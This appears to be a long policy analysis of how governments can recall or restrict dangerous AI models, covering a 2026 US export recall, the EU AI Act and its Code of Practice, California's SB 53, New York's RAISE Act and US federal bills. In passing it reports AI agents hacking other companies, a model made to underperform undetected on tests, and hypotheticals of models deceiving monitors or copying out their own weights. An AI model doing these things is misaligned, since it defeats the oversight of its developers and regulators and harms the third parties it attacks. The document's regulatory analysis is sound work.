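Some evidence weighs against a purely political explanation. The warning came from an Anthropic investor, Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and Lutnick lifted the controls in less than three weeks. An official also told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because they did not surpass Mythos's level. But officials did not publish the tests behind that comparison, so outsiders could not check whether the government had treated similar models alike.

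### What a recall power needs

Anthropic could withdraw the models in under five hours because their weights had stayed on its servers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as Anthropic's servers in this case. An open-weight model has no such chokepoint.

A fast recall can be useful, but a legislature would need to add five things that were missing or inadequate in June.

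The government should have to state its finding in writing. Officials variously mentioned the bypass, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the need to strengthen the government's own systems before such models spread. A better filter could address the first concern and closer vetting of users the second, but Anthropic could not address the third by changing its models. A written finding would also limit the scope of an order. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who were deliberately given it with fewer safeguards.

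The developer also needs notice, with enough evidence to test the government's claim. Ninety minutes' notice without details would be too little even for a company that wanted to cooperate. If the danger is too urgent for notice, the law could allow an immediate suspension that expires after a few days unless the government justifies it. Customers also need warning where possible, since some will have built products on the model.

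A cure period would give the developer time to repair the fault. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. While training it, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity questions to an older model and kept Fable 5 available for other work. It could also have searched for earlier misuse, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The government says Anthropic was unwilling to fix anything until it received the order. A formal cure period would put such a refusal on record, which would strengthen the case for a recall.

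The conditions for ending a recall should address the fault that was found. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift them. Along with the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for tests. These commitments may be sensible, but some went well beyond repairing the fault, and the company made them while its best products were under a government order.

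Finally, the developer and affected customers need a fast appeal, because ordinary litigation was too slow for an order that lasted 18 days. A court or independent panel could hear the case within a week. It should be able to finish the case even if the government withdraws the order first. Otherwise officials could avoid a ruling by lifting the restriction.

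## The EU AI Act's duties to notify, reassess and secure

The Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 under export rules written mainly for goods and technical know-how. The European Union has a law written for AI models, the AI Act. It puts extra duties on any company, including American ones, that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. But the Act sorts models mostly by the computing power used to train them, so a surprising test result often doesn't start a deadline under the Act itself. The rules that deal most directly with surprises are in a voluntary code of practice.

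### Two ways for a model to have systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A frontier model already classified as having systemic risk can therefore cross a company's capability threshold later without any change in its legal status.

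Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can change this threshold and supplement it with benchmarks as chips and algorithms improve.

### When the two-week period starts

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". For a large model, the two weeks usually start when the developer learns that the condition will be met, because developers plan computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* describes. The European Commission says in its published answers to developers' questions that it expects them to estimate the total computing power before a large pre-training run begins.

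The estimate is simple arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company books 20,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second. Together they do 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second and pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days. If the company plans to train for three months, it knows before training begins that the model will pass that threshold, and its two weeks to notify the Commission start then. The Commission receives the notice before anyone can test the model, so the notice can't describe what the model turns out to do.

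The AI Act and the Commission's guidance differ on whether a developer must notify the Commission when a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations proves unexpectedly capable. Article 52 ties the duty to high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, it requires the developer of a small model that matches the most capable models to notify within two weeks of the model reaching that level, even if the developer has not yet noticed, though a fine would require intent or negligence. But the Commission says it does not expect developers of models below the threshold to notify it, or to comply with the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model.

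This guidance isn't law, and a court could prefer the literal reading. But the Commission would struggle to fine a company for not sending a notice that the Commission had said it didn't expect. In practice, no deadline starts to run for such a model until the Commission acts.

### Designation after training

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and use of tools. An existing model could therefore qualify for designation because of what it can do with new tools.

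artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, and that they can issue an alert by simple majority. Under Article 90, they need only "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. They must give their reasons and the relevant facts. With the support of a third of the members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

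This process suits models that outsiders can test. If users found that a small, publicly available model could write working exploits, the panel could act on their evidence. The panel is much less likely to hear about a model that only a company's staff have used. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to decide after an alert.

A developer can contest the classification in two ways. One is to argue, when notifying the Commission of a model, that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The developer might, for instance, submit evidence that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally don't count, because the Commission considers that they reduce a risk the model still presents. Under that approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had the same status despite their different filters. The duties apply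 while the Commission considers the arguments.

If the Commission has designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months and must give detailed new reasons. Six months is a long wait because the Act's definition compares models with the frontier, and rivals may have overtaken the model well before then.

### The four duties in Article 55

Once a model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to:

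- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties continue after the first tests, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability has to assess it and reduce the risk. But Article 55 doesn't tell the developer to report the discovery itself. The reporting duty concerns incidents, and a high score on a hacking test is not an incident. The article also leaves open how much cybersecurity is "adequate" and how quickly the developer must improve it. (Compensation for victims comes under separate law, mainly the EU Product Liability Directive.)

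### Models that only staff have used

Critics object that the Act is weak before a model's release, when most of the events at OpenAI and Anthropic took place. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also describes such models as excluded. Under this exclusion alone, Astra would have been outside the Act until September 3.

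Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it can cover a model before release. The duty to notify before a model passes the computing threshold would make little sense if the Act covered models only after release. Article 55 mentions risks from development. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission also considers that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there.

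The Act is probably best read as covering a model during training if the developer means to sell it in the EU, but not a pure research model that no product depends on. That boundary is uncertain because the Commission treats all versions that one developer makes from the same large pre-training run as a single model. If the company had already released one version in the EU, a research version from the same run would be hard to exclude. So whether the Act covered the internal research model in the Hugging Face breach may depend on which pre-training run it came from.

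### Risk tiers and forecasts in the Code of Practice

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the July 2025 Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Each signatory writes a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company chooses the tiers for each risk, but must define them by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*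 did not describe these safeguards for Critical models, though the company has a separate framework for European law.

For each of these risks, the framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. For example, after OpenAI began treating models as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, a forecast based on its own levels would have estimated when it would have its first Critical model. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions.

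A signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and may need to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

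This is stricter than OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model, which did not clearly apply to a forecast. But it is more flexible, because the company can resume as soon as it judges the risk acceptable again.

### Security goals

A signatory to the Code must name the attackers that its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure. The Code's examples of insiders range from senior researchers and industrial spies to an AI model that copies out its own weights. A security goal that left out sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did, would be hard to reconcile with this list.

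The Code then lists specific measures for unreleased weights. The company must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and set alerts for when someone copies them to an unapproved device. At least every six months, it must check who has access. With this register, a company could quickly find old checkpoints that a security upgrade might otherwise miss.

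The Code lets signatories phase in security as a model's capabilities grow, so a company that underestimates its model will probably protect it too lightly until it discovers the mistake. The Code then requires stronger protection, but doesn't expressly require the company to look for earlier thefts. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

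### Model Reports and incident deadlines

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release.

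The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's argument. Further training, new tools, more computing power during use and better testing methods can all provide such grounds. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. If it discovers an ability in a model that people already use, it must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, but the company decides when to approve it. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months.

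The deadlines for serious incidents are much firmer. They start when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
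| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. A near miss has no separate deadline, but it can be a reason to update the Model Report.

### When a forecast proves wrong

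Neither the Act nor the Code penalises a developer merely for a forecast that turns out wrong. If a company gave a 10% chance that a model would reach its top cyber tier by the end of the year, and one did so in August, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But the Code requires the company to justify its estimates, so a forecast without serious reasoning behind it could breach the Code.

A material change in a model's capabilities can be a reason for a signatory to reassess its whole framework. The company must then update the framework without undue delay and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. It must also decide again whether the model's risks are acceptable. The safety margin has to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company that keeps underestimating its models should use a wider margin.

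The Code sets no fixed deadline for telling the AI Office that an unreleased model has passed a tier. The office might learn of it from the revised framework, the Model Report at release, or informal contact with the company. The Code also doesn't require the company to stop for a set time or wait for outside approval.

### The deadlines applied to Astra

The table applies the European deadlines to OpenAI's August 6 conclusion about Astra and its September 3 release of the model, assuming that OpenAI relied on the Code and that European users got access on the day of release.

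| Duty | Date for Astra | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after OpenAI knew that training would pass 10<sup>25</sup>, probably long before August | The computing power, and whether OpenAI sent a notice |
| Have an approved framework | August 20, two weeks before release | Whether OpenAI's European framework covered Critical models by then |
| Act on unacceptable risks before proceeding | From August 6 at the latest | How OpenAI judged the risk under that framework |
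| Send the Model Report | September 3, or September 24 with the extension | Whether and when OpenAI sent it |
| Update the Model Report | A "reasonable" time after new evidence | Whether the AI Security Institute's results of September 28 led to an update |
| Report a serious incident | None, because a test result is not an incident | Nothing, unless the tests themselves caused harm |

None of the fixed notice periods in the table starts from the discovery on August 6. If Astra had been below the computing threshold and Article 52 were read literally, counting from the discovery would have given OpenAI until about August 21. But Astra was almost certainly above the threshold, and the Act assumes that the Commission already knew about such a model.

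The deadline for a framework may also have had little effect, because an existing framework could satisfy it even if the company was still working out what a Critical model needed. OpenAI's public announcement on August 7 came sooner than anything the Act or the Code clearly required.

### Powers to restrict or recall a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to ask for the model's weights and for the same access as the developer's own staff. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests.

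Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and can make binding any commitments the developer offers.

A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined, whereas refusing the White House's request about GPT-5.6 carried no such liability. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can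 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. The Commission may well have that power over a model bound for the European market, but these rules do not require developers to wait for approval.

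An interim measure requires both a risk of serious damage and apparent evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so the Commission could not impose one on a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. The power might also be open to challenge. The Commission bases it on articles that authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings over fines, and a developer could argue that blocking a release goes well beyond that. The regulation took effect on August 10, four days after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

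### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. This extension may also cover a version released in 2026 if an earlier version was on the market before August 2025, because the Commission treats all of a developer's versions from one pre-training run as the same model. Further training could have made the newer version much more capable.

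Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal powers if these fail. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesperson took a sharper tone, telling developers to get their models under control and saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

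In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of the new powers, an AI Office investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic prompted by their agents hacking other companies (cited in Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the case could settle more about how it applies to internal models than any of the Commission's guidance has. But the case concerns what the models did, and a developer that had only discovered a dangerous ability would raise a different question.

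Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office can now demand information that a developer hasn't volunteered, but it first has to suspect that such information exists.

### A voluntary code with self-set tiers

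The forecasts, the tiers and the deadlines in days are all in the Code, which a company can decline to sign. A company that declines must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so, but it isn't bound by the Code's detailed terms. A regulator can easily establish that a signatory's incident report was three days late, whereas Article 55's "without undue delay" leaves room for argument. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies some reason to sign.

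Letting companies define their own tiers is harder to defend. A developer could set its top tier so high that no model would reach it soon, or describe a tier so loosely that its staff can always find a reason to keep a model below it. Two companies with equally dangerous models might also decide differently about whether to proceed.

The usual argument for letting developers set their own limits is that they understand their models best and that statutory limits would soon be out of date. As a check, the Code requires a company to justify its tiers, show the AI Office the unredacted framework and generally have independent experts test the model. If the company can't find qualified testers despite an early search, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

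These checks would be more convincing if the AI Office could examine many models closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Minimum tiers for the four named risks would make its job easier by letting it compare companies against the same levels. The Commission could encourage signatories to adopt these tiers by updating the Code. It plans to consider an update at least every two years, or sooner if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm.

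## Reporting duties in California and New York

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, but none for reporting that an unreleased model has become dangerous. Statutes in California and New York take a similar approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under both laws, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability usually doesn't have to report it immediately, because no incident, as the law defines it, has occurred yet. The developer may still be legally required to act, mainly if it has promised to do so.

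### Who must publish what in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it. The act does not cover a small model that proves surprisingly capable. Its heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

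A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore set a very high threshold and still comply.

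The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the last category excludes cyberattacks in which a hacker closely directs the model, one of the main dangers Anthropic and OpenAI were guarding against in 2026.

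A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Release means making the model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or testing. Restricted access for customers would therefore count as release, but use by the developer's own staff would not.

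A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are the only regular way under the act that the state might learn of a dangerous ability before a model's release.

### Whether a discovery is an incident

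A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
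- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The first three kinds of incident require harm. A theft of model weights counts as an incident only if someone is hurt, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must report such a theft within five days. The fourth kind, deception by the model, requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

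A test result showing that a model can break into well-defended systems fits none of these. It might fit the fourth if the developer also found that the model had deliberately underperformed on earlier tests to hide the ability. OpenAI's testers got Astra to underperform undetected, but they did so mostly by instructing it to, and the exclusion for evaluations would probably cover that.

The legislature seems to have wanted reporting to cover more than the four items on the statute's list. It found that incident reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a court would be unlikely to use that general purpose to add a fifth item to a specific list.

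Two other provisions limit a developer's ability to conceal a discovery. The developer may stay silent, but it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General about company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee may therefore be free to report a discovery that the company has no duty to report.

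### New York's law after the amendment

The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature passed it in 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it also required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

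Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that largely copies California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act now identifies large developers by revenue rather than computing power.

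New York's law no longer bans releasing dangerous models. A large developer still can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer could meet the filing requirement however dangerous its model is.

New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so its law has the same gap. But its deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can pass them on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and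 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies.

### How a company's promise becomes binding

Both laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to isolate a model's weights within three days after the model reaches the company's cyber threshold. Neither statute requires this, but once the company has published the promise, breaking it is a violation. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

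These sums are small for the companies concerned. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company that size is 3%. Neither act specifies how to count violations when, for example, a company leaves ten copies of the weights unprotected for a month.

SB 53 is also weak at detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let companies write the technical details, but it doesn't justify leaving their compliance unchecked.

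The route also depends on where a company makes its promise. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model was in its *Preparedness Framework*, but the company has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law. The Attorney General could argue that both documents count, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI could answer that the law binds it only to the document it published to comply. A company can avoid this argument by keeping its most demanding promises out of both documents.

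### Rewriting the framework first

A company can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is material, both states require the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and neither act forbids a company from weakening a safeguard just as a model becomes capable enough to need it. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promises to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

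The timing of a change to the framework matters. Suppose the company that promised to isolate its weights within three days discovers on May 1 that its model has crossed the threshold. If it waits until May 10 to weaken the promise, it has already broken it, and nothing in either act suggests that a later edit undoes the breach. If it rewrites the framework on May 2, it has until June 1 to publish the new text and may escape the duty altogether.

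The Attorney General would have some arguments against the second course. The acts require a developer to publish the framework it complies with, so the public version arguably binds the company until it posts a replacement. A company that left the old promise on its website while following the new one might be making a misleading statement about its compliance. The framework must also describe what triggers an update, so a sudden rewrite could violate the framework's own procedure. None of these arguments would stop a company from weakening its framework if it published the new version on the day it adopted it.

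A legislature could close this gap by requiring that the framework in force on the day of discovery govern that model until a regulator agrees to a change. The company could still improve its safeguards or revise its policy for later models.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a large developer with offices in both states finishes training a model on March 1, 2027, when both laws will apply. Its staff start using the model. On May 1, tests show that the model exceeds the company's cyber threshold. The model has not harmed or deceived anyone. The company last sent its quarterly summaries on March 31 and plans to release the model on July 15.

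| Notice | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, California | Office of Emergency Services | None, because there is no incident |
| Critical safety incident, New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None, for the same reason |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Both offices | June 30 |
| Changed framework, with reasons | The public | 30 days after any material change |
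| Transparency report | The public | July 15, or earlier if outside customers get access |
| New York disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No new filing unless the listed details change |

The states might not hear of the discovery for 60 days, or for 90 if the tests had taken place on April 1. Even then, they might not learn much from the summary, because it covers risk from internal use. The company could truthfully report that a few monitored employees pose little danger, without saying much about what a thief could do with the model. California lets the company choose a longer reporting schedule if it is reasonable, while New York's office has to agree to one.

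Small changes to the facts would make the deadlines earlier. If the company also learned on May 1 that the model had been deceiving its monitors to hide the ability, and the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to report to New York by May 4 and to California by May 16. If the company's framework promised to tell both states within five days whenever a model crossed a threshold, the company would have to do so by May 6 or risk a penalty in each state.

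### California's first year

SB 53's first prominent test came in July, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. The state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would not have covered OpenAI's discovery about Astra two weeks earlier, because it still depends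 on what a model does rather than what it can do.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

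Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so it is hard to tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries beginning January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On November 18, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand the law with wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers would help most with a model that proves unexpectedly capable during training,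 since the state would no longer depend on the company to recognise the danger. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, as bringing SB 53 closer to what he thinks it should have been.

### Warning the government before harm

A duty to report capabilities would fill the gap more directly. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a clearinghouse for evidence that a model has abilities useful for both harm and defence. Anyone who finds such an ability would report it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or under a legal duty. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to defenders, who would analyse them further and respond. The aim is to give the government, developers and others as much time as possible to prepare.

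Under such a system, the government and major software makers could have learned about Mythos Preview's exploits while Anthropic was still testing the model internally. Anthropic did something similar through Project Glasswing, but the company decided when to start and whom to include.

One objection is that the reports themselves could be dangerous. A detailed account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help anyone who stole it, and a clearinghouse would keep many such accounts in one place. Companies would also worry that rivals could learn their secrets. The coordinator could reduce both risks by circulating only the type of ability, its severity and the defences it threatens. The prompts and methods would stay with the developer, where inspectors could examine them. But defenders sometimes need those details to prepare a fix, and the public would have little way to check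 whether the coordinator was acting on the reports.

False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers run 200 tests for dangerous abilities in a year and the ability is present in 10 cases. If the tests detect nine of those 10 and wrongly flag a tenth of the other 190, the coordinator gets 28 reports, 19 of them false. Requiring a report whenever a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold would add more false alarms. In Project Glasswing, some software maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down because warnings were arriving faster than they could act on them.

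A false report does much less harm than a mistaken order to withdraw a model, however. If it leads only to a confidential notice and a few days of further testing, nine early warnings may justify 19 false alarms. The law could therefore require notice on suspicion, but require stronger evidence before it restricts release.

New York might be able to require developers to report capabilities without passing another statute. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. A developer could argue that a duty to report capabilities goes beyond a law focused on incidents, but the power is broad, and the office could start with a short confidential form.

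## Federal bills and the White House accord in the United States

Even if New York's new office required a confidential form about dangerous capabilities, it would have little power to stop the models it learned about. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government keep a dangerous model off the market, but none had become law. Anthropic had drafted a fourth, and six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House.

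*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that the three congressional bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and stronger state laws would stay in force. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and when.

| Proposal | Who tests models | What can stop a model | Status on December 4 |
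|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | A government power to block | New version from Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft of December 2 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court order | Under revision |

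The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), a Republican and a Democrat, first put its rules into a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, then introduced them as a separate bill on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending in a House committee. According to FAI, a think tank that praised that version, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

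Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This duty arises when a developer plans a release, rather than when it discovers something about the model. In a licensing system like this, the regulator usually doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because the model can't go on the market until the developer has justified its release.

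This suits a technology whose dangers are hard to prove, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. As a hypothetical example, if the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model would let someone cause $5 billion in damage, the expected loss is $500 million. A regulator could refuse approval on that evidence, but a government that had to show the damage was likely would lose its case. The developer, which knows the model best, would also have a strong reason to produce better evidence. If the regulator refused in time, customers would not lose a product they had already built on, as Fable 5's customers did.

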